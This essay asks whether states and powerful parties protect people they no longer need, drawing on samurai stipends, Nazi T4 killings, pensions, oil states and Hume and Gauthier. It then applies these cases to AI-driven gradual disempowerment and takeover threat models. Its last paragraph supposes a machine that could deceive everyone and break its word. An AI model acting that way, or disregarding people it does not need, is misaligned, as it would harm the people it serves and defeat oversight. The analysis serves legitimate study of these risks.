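Japan's samurai had far more power than crofters or sharecroppers when their rulers stopped needing them. They were hereditary warriors, and many had long worked as officials for one of the country's 250 to 300 local lords. In 1868 a group of lower-ranking samurai overthrew the shogun, the military ruler, and set up a government in the emperor's name. It introduced conscription in 1873, so it no longer needed a separate warrior class. But it had taken over the lords' duty to pay the samurai hereditary stipends.

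*The Economic Rehabilitation of the Samurai in the Early Meiji Period* (Harootunian, 1960) counts about 1.8 million samurai in 400,000 families, or roughly 5 per cent of the population. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* (Yamada, 2021) reports that their stipends took more than 30 per cent of state spending. *Stipends*, an online encyclopedia entry from Samurai Archives, puts them at up to half of state revenue around 1873.

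### Turning stipends into bonds

In 1873 the government began to tax the stipends, and that December it invited samurai who received less than 100 koku a year to give theirs up. A koku is about 180 litres of rice, traditionally enough to feed one person for a year. According to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*, those who accepted got six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds paying 8 per cent interest. The government extended the offer to all samurai in 1874, but only 94,656 accepted within three years. In 1876 it made the exchange compulsory and paid entirely in bonds, which it promised to redeem within 30 years.

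The bond terms favoured people with small stipends, according to the scale in Basco and Tang's *The Samurai Bond*. A lord with 80,000 yen a year got bonds worth five times that amount at 5 per cent interest, which paid him 20,000 yen a year and cut his income by 75 per cent. A samurai with 120 yen got 11 times his stipend at 6 per cent and lost 34 per cent. One with 20 yen got 14 times his stipend at 7 per cent and lost 2 per cent. Samurai Archives puts the smallest loss at 10 per cent.

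Even a small loss was hard to bear because most stipends were already meagre. Harootunian reports that 310,971 former samurai received bonds worth 113 million yen, an average of about 363 yen each. At 7 per cent, that paid about 25 yen a year, which at Tokyo prices in the early 1870s would have bought rice for a family of four and nothing else. Many families lost their bonds through speculation. The state did better, with its annual payments falling from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million after the exchange, according to Basco and Tang.

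Four major revolts broke out within a year. In the largest, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, more than 30,000 former samurai followed Saigō Takamori, who had helped lead the revolution. The government's army defeated them, and the vast majority of samurai never joined.

Many samurai had found other work by then or soon would. Yamada cites an estimate that the new state employed about 30 per cent of former samurai, who at first held nearly 80 per cent of public posts. Others opened schools or borrowed from the government to start businesses. The government supported 342 business projects, and 46 per cent of them had good financial results. More than half of samurai households eventually had an income from state employment or business. Others became poor, and Harootunian quotes an official report from 1883 that describes former samurai in Okayama pulling rickshaws or going hungry.

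### Arms, connections and legal claims

Yamada thinks the government chose carefully whom to help. It gave jobs and opportunities to samurai with money or administrative skill because they could have led a serious revolt, but it kept them out of the army. It also strengthened the army before abolishing samurai privileges, and cut the land tax in 1877, partly so that landlords would not support the rebels.

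Samurai who had fought on the losing side in 1868 did much worse at first. Sakeda and Akita report that the new government cut their stipends almost to subsistence level before 1869. *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* describes cuts of up to 97 per cent for the largest stipends in one group. These men had inherited their stipends, as the winners had, so a hereditary claim offered little protection without power behind it. The comparison is imperfect because the victorious domains had been reducing stipends too.

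The bonds proved more secure than the stipends. The government finished redeeming them in 1906, nearly 30 years after the last samurai revolt, when it had little to fear from the holders. One likely reason is that a default would have damaged Japan's national banks. In 1879 samurai and nobles supplied 76 per cent of these banks' capital, much of it in these bonds. The bonds also gave their owners a reason to want the government to survive.

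Fellow-feeling is harder to measure, but the men in charge were samurai themselves. Sakeda and Akita describe Abei Iwane, a former samurai from a defeated domain who wanted to give up his stipend. The governor of Fukushima, also a former samurai, kept obstructing him, probably because he feared that Abei and others like him would end up destitute. Abei was furious and wrote that anyone who receives an unearned income for even one day deprives somebody else of a day's labour. The governor eventually let him give up the stipend, and Abei later became vice-president of Japan's House of Representatives.

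Japan's tenant farmers had no such friends. They grew much of the country's food, which made them more useful than idle samurai. Yet landlords squeezed them, and the government sided with the landlords and never offered the farmers bonds. Many samurai could read, keep accounts and run a district, so their settlement doesn't show that rulers will look after people with nothing to offer.

### Killing people for being a burden

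In 1920 two German professors, the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche, argued in *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living* for killing some disabled and incurably ill people. They asked readers to imagine a battlefield covered with dead young men, and then an asylum whose staff devote great care to the inmates. They described the inmates' lives as not just worthless but "of negative value", and said their deaths would free the state of a burden.

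Their central question is whether a life can permanently lose all value "for the bearer of that life and for society". This combines two different questions, whether a life is worth living to the person and whether it is useful to others. A dying man in agony may decide that his life is no longer worth living, however much others need him. A cheerful asylum patient may cost the state money but have no reason to want to die. Compassion might justify helping the man but can't justify killing the patient.

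Binding ruled out killing anyone who wanted to live, and Lifton, in *The Nazi Doctors*, describes a proposal for a panel of a doctor, a psychiatrist and a lawyer to judge each case. But Hoche claimed that some patients, whom he called *Ballastexistenzen* ("human ballast"), were in a state of "mental death". *The debate about the »annihilation of life unworthy of life«* explains that such people supposedly had no will to live or to die. This made Binding's rule against killing anyone who wanted to live nearly useless, because it no longer protected patients whom a doctor had judged to be in this state.

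The book met considerable opposition. One opponent, the asylum director Ewald Meltzer, asked the parents of disabled children in his care whether they would accept a painless end to their child's life if experts judged the child incurable. To his dismay, 119 of the 162 who replied said yes. Parents who said yes might not have handed over a child to be killed, but the survey suggests that family ties could not be relied on to protect everyone.

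The Nazis repeated the argument about cost in their propaganda. A poster from about 1938, translated in Fandom's *Action T4*, put the lifetime cost of a disabled man at 60,000 Reichsmark and added "that is your money too".

In the autumn of 1939, Hitler signed a secret authorisation for doctors to kill disabled patients and backdated it to 1 September, the day the war began. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program* describes the operation, called T4 after its address, Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin. T4 sent hospitals and asylums questionnaires that focused particularly on whether each patient could work. Teams of three doctors decided from the forms who should die. From January 1940, staff took those patients to one of six killing centres, gassed them with carbon monoxide and sent their families false death certificates.

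Usefulness, past or present, could save a patient's life under T4. Early in 1941, its leaders told the assessors to select everyone who could not do productive work even inside an institution, not only the "mentally dead". Assessors were also supposed to spare veterans who had been wounded or decorated at the front.

By August 1941, T4 had killed 70,273 people by its own count. According to JewishGen, a genealogy website, a statistician named Edmund Brandt then calculated the savings in food, clothing and accommodation. He put the saving on food alone at about 142 million Reichsmark over ten years, or roughly 55 pfennigs per victim per day. The food saving in a year was less than 0.02 per cent of Germany's national income at the time.

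Such a small saving cannot explain the murders by itself. The United States and Sweden had asylums to pay for too, and they sterilised tens of thousands of people, many of them disabled, often without meaningful consent, but they did not build killing centres. The Nazis also believed they were purifying the German race. Material motives seem to have mattered more in occupied Poland and nearby areas, where patients, like crofters, occupied places that other people wanted. The SS and police murdered some 30,000 patients there by the autumn of 1941 to make room for ethnic German settlers.

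### What the protests stopped

The T4 killings did not stay secret. In 1940 a judge, Lothar Kreyssig, filed a complaint of murder, since killing patients was still illegal under German law, but the Justice Ministry forced him to retire. On 3 August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, condemned the killings in a sermon. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe in old age, and neither would soldiers who came home crippled. Some Nazi leaders wanted to hang him, but Joseph Goebbels feared that this would lose the support of the region's Catholics during the war.

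Hitler ordered an end to the central programme on 24 August, partly in response to Galen, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *“Euthanasia” Killings*. The gassing of patients at the six centres largely stopped. But T4 had already killed as many people as its planners originally expected, 65,000 to 75,000, so the protests may have had less effect than the timing suggests. JewishGen notes, however, that the original figure proved to be an underestimate.

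Doctors went on killing disabled children, and from August 1942 they resumed killing adults more discreetly, with drugs, injections and starvation. The victims later included elderly patients, people injured in bombing raids and foreign forced labourers. Historians estimate that the programme killed about 250,000 people, so the gassings before the halt account for little more than a quarter of the deaths. Galen's sermon made public, organised killing politically risky for the regime, but the patients still depended on the people who ran the wards.

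### Disability rights since the war

Disabled people have since gained much stronger legal protection, partly by organising. In 1977 more than 100 disabled protesters and their supporters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for nearly a month. They left after the government signed rules barring organisations that received federal money from discriminating against disabled people. In 2006 the United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which more than 180 states have joined. It reaffirms disabled people's right to life and requires states to treat them as equals before the law, support them in living in the community and ensure an adequate standard of living. None of these rights depends on being able to work, or on settling which theory of moral worth is correct.

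No court enforces the convention worldwide. In 2016 the UN committee that monitors it found that British welfare cuts had led to grave or systematic violations of disabled people's rights. The British government rejected the finding, and the committee could not compel it to act. The US Senate fell five votes short of approving the convention in 2012. Many countries still let guardians make decisions for disabled adults, or keep people in institutions because support at home is not available.

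National laws can be more effective. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Alabama had an emergency plan that described people with severe intellectual disabilities as unlikely candidates for ventilators. Federal officials used anti-discrimination law to make the state withdraw it in April 2020. But somebody had to notice the plan and complain. People who can't speak for themselves rely heavily on relatives and advocates to do this, so they remain more exposed than people who can organise a protest.

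### Why workers pay for pensioners

Retired people receive far more money than samurai or asylum patients did, although most no longer do paid work. Rich countries spend on average about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, and Italy spends about twice that share. Most pensioners worked for decades, but a government that cared only about future output would not pay them for past work.

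Votes may help pensioners resist cuts without being the main reason they have pensions. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. But pensions also exist where votes have little influence. Otto von Bismarck introduced them in imperial Germany in 1889, hoping to win workers away from socialism, and the Soviet Union paid them too. In 2004 the economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that democracies spent no more on pensions than non-democracies with similar incomes and populations.

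Many pensioners' belief that they have earned their money through contributions is politically powerful but only partly true. Ida May Fuller, who received the first monthly Social Security cheque in 1940, had paid in $24.75 and collected almost $23,000 before she died. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled that contributions do not give workers a contractual right to benefits. It allowed the government to stop the pension of Ephram Nestor, who had paid into Social Security for 19 years but had been deported for having once been a communist.

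Family ties give workers a more immediate reason to support pensions. Without pensions, many adults would have to house their parents or pay their rent. Workers also expect to grow old themselves. A woman of 30 pays for today's pensioners in the hope that people not yet born will one day pay for her. She can support the system purely out of self-interest, as long as she trusts it to last.

People who expect to grow old do not always protect those who already are. The Aché, who foraged in the forests of Paraguay, sometimes abandoned or killed old people who could no longer keep up, according to the anthropologists Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado. Those who did this could expect to grow old themselves, but a small group that moved camp constantly may not have been able to wait for slow walkers. Greek pensioners had votes, contribution records and children, but after 2010 Greece cut their pensions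 repeatedly because foreign lenders, who would never have to live on a Greek pension, demanded savings as a condition of their loans.

### A party that will never grow old

The owner of a great many machines would be in a position somewhat like those lenders'. He would grow old but never need a public pension, so he would have little selfish reason to keep one going for others. He might still care about his parents, or an old teacher who had no savings. Machines in charge would have no parents and would not age as people do. Galen's warning that anyone might become unproductive would give them no reason for restraint, unless they expected newer machines to replace them and wanted a rule that protected the obsolete.

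Votes and legal claims could carry over better, because a machine could accept an election result or honour a contract without ever growing old. But they have not always protected people. Greek pensioners could vote and still had their pensions cut, Nestor lost his Social Security benefits despite a long record of contributions, and German patients were killed even though murder was illegal. Japan's bonds were safer because the government needed the banks that held them. A dominant party that needed neither workers nor lenders would have no such reason to keep paying.

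The cases differ in all the ways that might explain their outcomes:

| Group | Power | Legal claim | Fellow-feeling | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samurai, 1876 | Arms, skills and connections | Stipends, then bonds | Strong, since the rulers were samurai | About 30 per cent of spending |
| German asylum patients, 1939–45 | Almost none of their own | Law of murder, which the state ignored | Weak among the planners, stronger among families and clergy | Very small |
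| Pensioners today | Votes | Pension laws and contribution records | Strong, through family and shared expectations | About 8 per cent of national income in rich countries |

The group that cost the least to support suffered by far the worst treatment, which is the opposite of what Binding and Hoche's argument would predict. Samurai and pensioners probably cost so much because they, or people who cared about them, had enough power to obtain the money, so the pattern doesn't show that being expensive protects anyone.

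Three cases cannot prove which of the other factors mattered most. The two groups that did better both had power, enforceable claims and sympathetic rulers, so any of these could have made the difference. The cases also come from different countries and periods, and Nazi racial ideology has no counterpart in the other two. Comparisons within a group are more informative. The samurai who lost the war of 1868 had less power than the winners and suffered deeper cuts. German patients who could work had a better chance of survival than fellow patients who could not.

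Young children are a better test of whether fellow-feeling alone can protect people. They have no votes or weapons and are expensive to raise, yet most parents protect them fiercely, even when they will never earn a living. But in Nazi Germany, at least 10,000 disabled children died in the killing programme. Health officials had encouraged parents to send them to special clinics, and many parents believed that the doctors there would treat their children.

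## Do states look after people they do not need?

Samurai, asylum patients and pensioners were each a small part of a population whose other members still worked, paid taxes and fought. If AI took over most work, a government might need almost none of its citizens. No government has ever been in that position, but some have needed their citizens less because they had oil revenue or fought with small armies.

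Rulers who need something from their people often have to bargain for it. In 1297 Edward I of England wanted taxes for a war in Flanders, and his barons and clergy objected. His government had to confirm Magna Carta and promise to take such taxes only with the common assent of the realm. A king with enough income from his own silver mines could have ignored their objections. The historian Charles Tilly thought that such bargains over taxes and soldiers shaped European states. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies his argument to public schools and the vote, attributing both partly to states' need for educated workers and motivated soldiers.

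Even a dictator needs police and soldiers who will obey him. When the Romanian army changed sides in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu was executed three days later.

But a ruler can need people badly and still give them little say. The Soviet Union depended on its workers and soldiers, and gave them schools and clinics but no free elections. A government may also provide schools to control people rather than to meet their demands. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach the next generation to obey.

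### Living on oil

Oil can make a government rich while employing very few people. Political scientists call a country whose government relies mainly on such income a rentier state. The resource curse is the disputed tendency of these states to neglect or repress citizens whose taxes and work they do not need.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross used data from 1971 to 1997 to compare 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for their wealth. He suggested three reasons. Rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so fewer people demand a say in government. They can also afford more police. And oil can make a country richer without the schooling and industrial jobs that help people organise.

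Something else might explain both the oil income and the lack of democracy. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country that comes to rely on it should become less democratic, or at least less democratic than it would otherwise have been. They found no such pattern, and in many of their tests greater reliance on resources went with more democracy.

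Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data and agreed with Haber and Menaldo about the years before the late 1970s. They pointed out that much of the long record contains almost no oil. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year, in 2007 dollars, until 1918. Only four did in 1949, but 49 did in 2006. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the producers' rate, or five times the rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person are counted as producers.

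Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to give them better terms, and nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976. This timing fits the idea of a bargain well, because oil frees a ruler from relying on taxpayers only when he gets the money.

Andersen and Ross also found a mistake in how Haber and Menaldo had interpreted the histories of 53 resource-reliant countries. Because most had become more democratic, Haber and Menaldo concluded that resources had helped or made no difference in 45 of them. But countries without oil had moved towards democracy faster, so oil could have slowed the change even in countries that became more democratic.

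This reply is convincing about the data but doesn't settle the cause. After 1980 democracy spread through Latin America and eastern Europe, where few countries lived on oil. Many oil states are in the Middle East, where few countries of any kind became democracies. Menaldo has since argued that weak governments turn to oil because they are bad at collecting taxes, which would reverse cause and effect. Andersen and Ross's result also concerns how long dictatorships last, so it doesn't show that oil income destroys democracies.

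Some oil-rich dictators do look after their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money.

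Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to what rulers fear. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, so he had a reason to win support with clinics and schools. Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea has faced coup plots but no comparable revolt.

The small Gulf monarchies fit the usefulness rule even less well. Qatar's citizens, about a tenth of its population, pay no income tax, and many have comfortable government jobs. Migrants do most of the building and cleaning, yet they have far fewer rights and the government can deport them. The rulers want the citizens' loyalty, and can afford to be generous because there are so few citizens.

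Norway did best. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. When prospectors found oil in 1969, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to its finance ministry, mentions this head start when asked whether other countries could copy Norway. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

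However, oil supplies only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue. The government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes, so Norway can't show what good institutions would do if a government didn't need its people.

### Mass armies and the vote

Governments once needed almost every healthy young man to fight their wars. France called up about eight million men in the First World War, roughly a fifth of its population. In a 2014 study of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage traced the rise and fall of such armies to technology. Railways made it possible to move and feed huge forces in the nineteenth century, and precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth.

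Technology may have had similar effects in the ancient world. Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper on competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons were limited to a small elite of chariot-riding warriors, who dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

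In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), a study of 20 countries over two centuries, Scheve and Stasavage argue that governments taxed the rich heavily mainly when they had conscripted the poor. If a miner had to risk his life, it seemed fair that the mine owner should pay more tax. The top rate of income tax in the United States rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Rates rose much less in countries that stayed out of the First World War. Giving more people the vote had little effect on top rates by itself.

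The United States ended conscription in 1973 and cut its top income tax rate from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988. This is what Scheve and Stasavage's theory predicts, though many politicians had also come to believe that high taxes were slowing the economy.

Soldiers sometimes got the vote too. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one gun, one vote", and parliament agreed in 1909 to let nearly all men vote. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to all adult men and most women over 30. But states that need soldiers don't always give them political rights. Black Americans fought in both world wars while Southern states kept most of them from voting. When Russia needed soldiers for its war in Ukraine, it offered volunteers large bonuses rather than political rights.

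Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that Western elites widened the vote because they feared revolution. On their account, the rich can try to calm an angry crowd by promising it money, but the crowd knows the rich can break that promise once people have gone home. Widening the vote is more convincing because it gives poor people power that lasts after the threat of revolution has passed. Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British electorate in 1832, said he wanted to make a revolution unnecessary.

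In 2004, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered a rival explanation for why elites widened the vote. Politicians who need only a few votes can win them with jobs and favours, but those who need many do better to promise things everyone can use, such as clean water and sewers. As British cities grew filthy and crowded, many people who already had the vote stood to gain from a shift towards such public services. On this account, the elite widened the vote for its own benefit, without needing to be threatened.

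There is good evidence that fear of unrest helped extend the vote in Britain in 1832. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the farm workers' riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect supporters of reform. Later extensions owed more to competition between parties, so fear and party competition probably each explain some of them. If fear mattered, people can win rights without being useful, provided they are dangerous.

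No Western country took the vote away when it stopped needing mass armies. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, two years before it ended conscription. People lost one of their claims on the government, but the government still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

### The intelligence curse

AI could remove these remaining needs all at once. Drago and Laine argue that income from AI would resemble income from oil because it takes enormous capital to produce, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and whoever receives it would not have to rely on ordinary people for money. Governments now benefit from providing schools, roads and fair courts because these make citizens more productive, but they would lose that benefit once AI does the work.

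Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. An oil state still needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries, and AI might replace them too. Oil also runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to train its citizens for other work. A government funded by AI would not have that reason.

Parents may still want human teachers, but *The Intelligence Curse* argues that governments will have less reason to pay for schools. Competition between countries could make this worse, because a government that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that spent the money on more AI.

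Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. They think the curse will have taken hold when public finances look more like those of Norway, the Democratic Republic of the Congo or Saudi Arabia. The Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, and Saudi Arabia gets 75 per cent from oil. But Norway and the Congo get similar shares from resources and treat their people very differently. The share shows how easily a government could do without its taxpayers, but it is little help in predicting what the government will do.

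The comparison with oil is also weak because an oil field can't move, while an AI company can book its profits in another country. In *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) warn that governments could lose tax revenue from workers without gaining as much from AI. The company would then no longer need its workers, and the government would be short of money. That would also be bad for citizens, though for a different reason than in an oil state.

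### When each institution stops needing people

Drago and Laine worry mainly about powerful people and organisations pursuing their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could lose control without anyone, human or machine, trying to seize it. A company hands decisions to AI because its competitors have done so, a ministry does the same to save money, and a lonely man talks to a chatbot because it is always patient. Each choice may be sensible, but together they reduce people's influence.

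People have economic influence because they earn wages and decide how to spend them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. If wages disappear, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and more reason to supply one another and the owners of AI.

Culture has also depended on people. Ideas needed human minds to spread, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to most of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread even if few people believe it.

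In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of people handing over their judgement to AI. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave above-average ratings to those with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. This suggests that people may give up some control willingly, but it doesn't show that a society is losing control of its culture.

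A government run largely by AI would need fewer taxpayers, soldiers and officials. It would also no longer depend on people who can refuse an order, as the Romanian army did when it refused. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and prevent protests. If AI drafts and interprets laws, they might become so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand their rights.

Losses in one area can spread to another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can pay lobbyists to block limits on the practice and run advertisements to make it seem normal.

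Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people control 90 of the 100 units an economy produces, and later control 900 of 90,000. They are ten times as rich, but their share has fallen from 90 per cent to 1 per cent, which is a relative loss. The loss becomes absolute if they can no longer obtain what they need, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and electricity, as in some of the wage models.

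Many people would accept the relative loss, since few of them have much say in the economy now. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose peoples have little influence over the states they live in. But people with 1 per cent of the economy may be unable to defend that share if someone else wants it.

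Kulveit and colleagues think an absolute loss could end in human extinction. They give plausible reasons for each step towards it but do not estimate how likely the whole sequence is, and no society has yet gone far enough through it to test their argument.

### Votes, courts and shared wealth

Rich democracies would already have elections and independent courts when jobs began to disappear, just as Norway had them when it found oil. Their voters would have years to notice the change, and pensioners already show that people who no longer work can use their votes to defend an income.

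Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and a government would risk less by ignoring voters once it no longer needed their work or feared their protests. Drago and Laine accept that institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time, but think they usually give in. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed almost all societies towards rigid hierarchies, and that industry later favoured those with educated workers and freer markets.

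Morris's pattern took generations to appear, and it is loose, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were industrial societies too. A democracy might last for many decades even if it went against its government's economic interests. Its citizens could use that time to strengthen it, but governments and companies would meanwhile be learning to manage without them.

AI could also make everyone rich, through shares or government payments. Drago and Laine welcome this but do not trust it to last, because people stay greedy and countries keep competing however rich they become.

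Government payments create another problem, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as shifting the burden. Governments now depend on their citizens for taxes. If a government taxed AI instead and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government, which could threaten to stop the payments. People would no longer have to rely on an employer to avoid poverty, but they would rely even more on the government staying honest.

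Private ownership avoids some of this, because a shareholder doesn't need an official's approval every month. But it may not preserve much influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to industrialists despite starting with far more wealth. Many of those landowners stayed rich for generations, though, so their loss was mostly relative.

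### Keeping governments dependent on people

One remedy is to keep people useful for longer. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that help workers rather than replace them, and to make AI cheap enough for individuals and small businesses to run themselves. A shopkeeper could then keep what she knows about her customers on her own computer instead of giving it to a company that might use it to compete with her. They also want better defences against AI-made pandemics and cyberattacks, because a disaster might persuade people to let a few companies or officials control AI.

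They admit that helping workers is only a temporary solution. In April 2025 they calculated that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, tasks that take a skilled person a month. They assumed that the length of task AI could handle would double every seven months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that rate, the same progress would take a little over four years, at least on the well-defined tasks that such tests use.

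Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring gradual disempowerment first, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own and tax AI income more heavily. Each person might have an AI delegate to argue for their interests in dealings too fast or complicated for them to follow. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because countries that adopted them could lose ground to countries that didn't. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

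Irwin and colleagues propose a more specific measure, a tax on tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text, often about the length of a short word, that language models read and write. AI companies already charge for them. With a 10 per cent tax, a company that charged a customer $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit too.

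Cloud companies, whose computers run many AI models, would check the number of tokens. If they could not verify it, they would charge a standard amount for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods do not yet work reliably, and that a company could avoid the checks by running a model on its own machines. The United States might also retaliate against countries that taxed its AI companies, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services.

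A tax on computing operations would be easier to check than a token tax. But unlike a token tax, it would halve if engineers halved the computing needed to write a thousand words, even though the AI replaced just as much human work.

Irwin and colleagues want to tax only final customers, so that the tax does not discourage investment. They would exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another. They present taxes of this kind as a way to stop the tax system favouring machines over workers, but a bank that replaced its clerks with AI would apparently escape the tax.

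They urge governments to act while governments still have an incentive to, and say in support that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim does not fit Oman's record on child deaths, but the case for acting while workers can still strike doesn't depend on it.

A token tax would pay for public services, but it would also give governments the kind of income that Drago and Laine fear. The tax falls on what people buy, so a government would collect more when its citizens had money to spend. That would give it some reason to care about their incomes, as long as the money came from wages or savings. If the government gave people the money they spent on AI, it would get back only a small part as tax.

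## What would restrain a party that no longer needs others?

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined a species that lives among people and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it could never make anyone feel its resentment. He thought the "laws of humanity" would bind us to give such creatures "gentle usage", but that we would owe them no justice and they would have no rights or property against us. They would have to hand over at once anything we wanted, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

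This follows from Hume's view of justice. By justice he meant mainly the rules of property and promises, and he argued that their whole merit lies in their usefulness to the public. He supported this with cases where the rules have no use and so don't bind. Nobody owns the air, because there is more than enough for everyone. After a shipwreck, a drowning man may grab a plank without asking whose it is. A good man who ends up among ruffians may arm himself with anyone's sword. Most people live between these extremes, with limited goods and limited kindness, and they all gain if everybody leaves other people's belongings alone. But the strong gain nothing by extending the rules to creatures that can't retaliate.

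A rule against robbing the creatures would be extremely useful to them. Hume doesn't count this benefit because he thinks society "supposes a degree of equality", so the creatures are not part of the public that justice serves. A critic can reasonably ask why he excludes them before asking what is useful.

He thought this was plainly our position toward animals. Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves as far above "barbarous Indians" as above animals, and had stopped treating them even humanely. In many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery, though he believed women usually had enough skill and charm to break up the men's alliance.

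Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, argues that Hume really had women in mind. His earlier *Treatise* gave only two conditions for justice, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness, but it also had a chapter on the special duties of chastity that society imposes on women. That raised the question of whether women had any part in making such rules. The *Enquiry* then added a third condition, a rough equality in the power to make one's resentment felt. Baier objects that people can benefit from rules they did not make, as children do from laws that adults write. On her most charitable reading, the passage only warns the weak that they cannot depend on rules made by the strong to protect them.

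It is less clear that any group of humans could be as weak as these creatures. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, cites the philosopher Simon Hope, who thinks the word "species" rules out such a large imbalance among people. Thomas Hobbes observed a century before the *Enquiry* that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by trickery or with help from others. But an owner guarded day and night by machines that could not be bribed might not have to worry about being killed in these ways.

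### Morality as a bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest alone in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His bargainers know who they are and what they own, and need not care about one another. Each begins with what they could get without the others and claims as much as possible of the extra that cooperation would produce. They then make concessions, and the rational bargain is the one that keeps the largest concession as small as possible, with each concession measured as a fraction of what the person making it stood to gain.

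Suppose a landowner can grow 40 sacks of grain alone, a labourer can grow 20 on her own plot, and together they can grow 100. The landowner can claim up to 80 sacks and the labourer up to 60, because beyond that the other would do better alone. Each can therefore gain up to 40 sacks by cooperating. If each gives up half of that gain, the landowner gets 60 sacks and the labourer gets 40. Any other division of the 100 sacks would make one of them give up more than half of that gain.

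Then the landowner buys a machine that lets him grow 120 sacks by himself, and the labourer's help would add only 5. She can grow 20 on her own plot, so they have nothing to bargain over. Gauthier forbids people to better their position by worsening someone else's, but only those who want to cooperate have a reason to accept this limit. The landowner no longer wants to cooperate, so the theory gives him no reason to leave her 20 sacks alone.

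Hume thought the laws of humanity would still protect those too weak to resist. Gauthier tried to build morality without relying on fellow-feeling, and he accepted that a morality tied to mutual benefit leaves animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "beyond the pale."

His theory also depends on how well the parties can judge one another's honesty. He thought it rational to be honest because others can often tell honest people from cheats, and will refuse to deal with cheats. A machine that could fool everyone would have no such reason to keep its word, even if it still needed people. A human owner is probably worse at deceiving people, but machines might help him do it.

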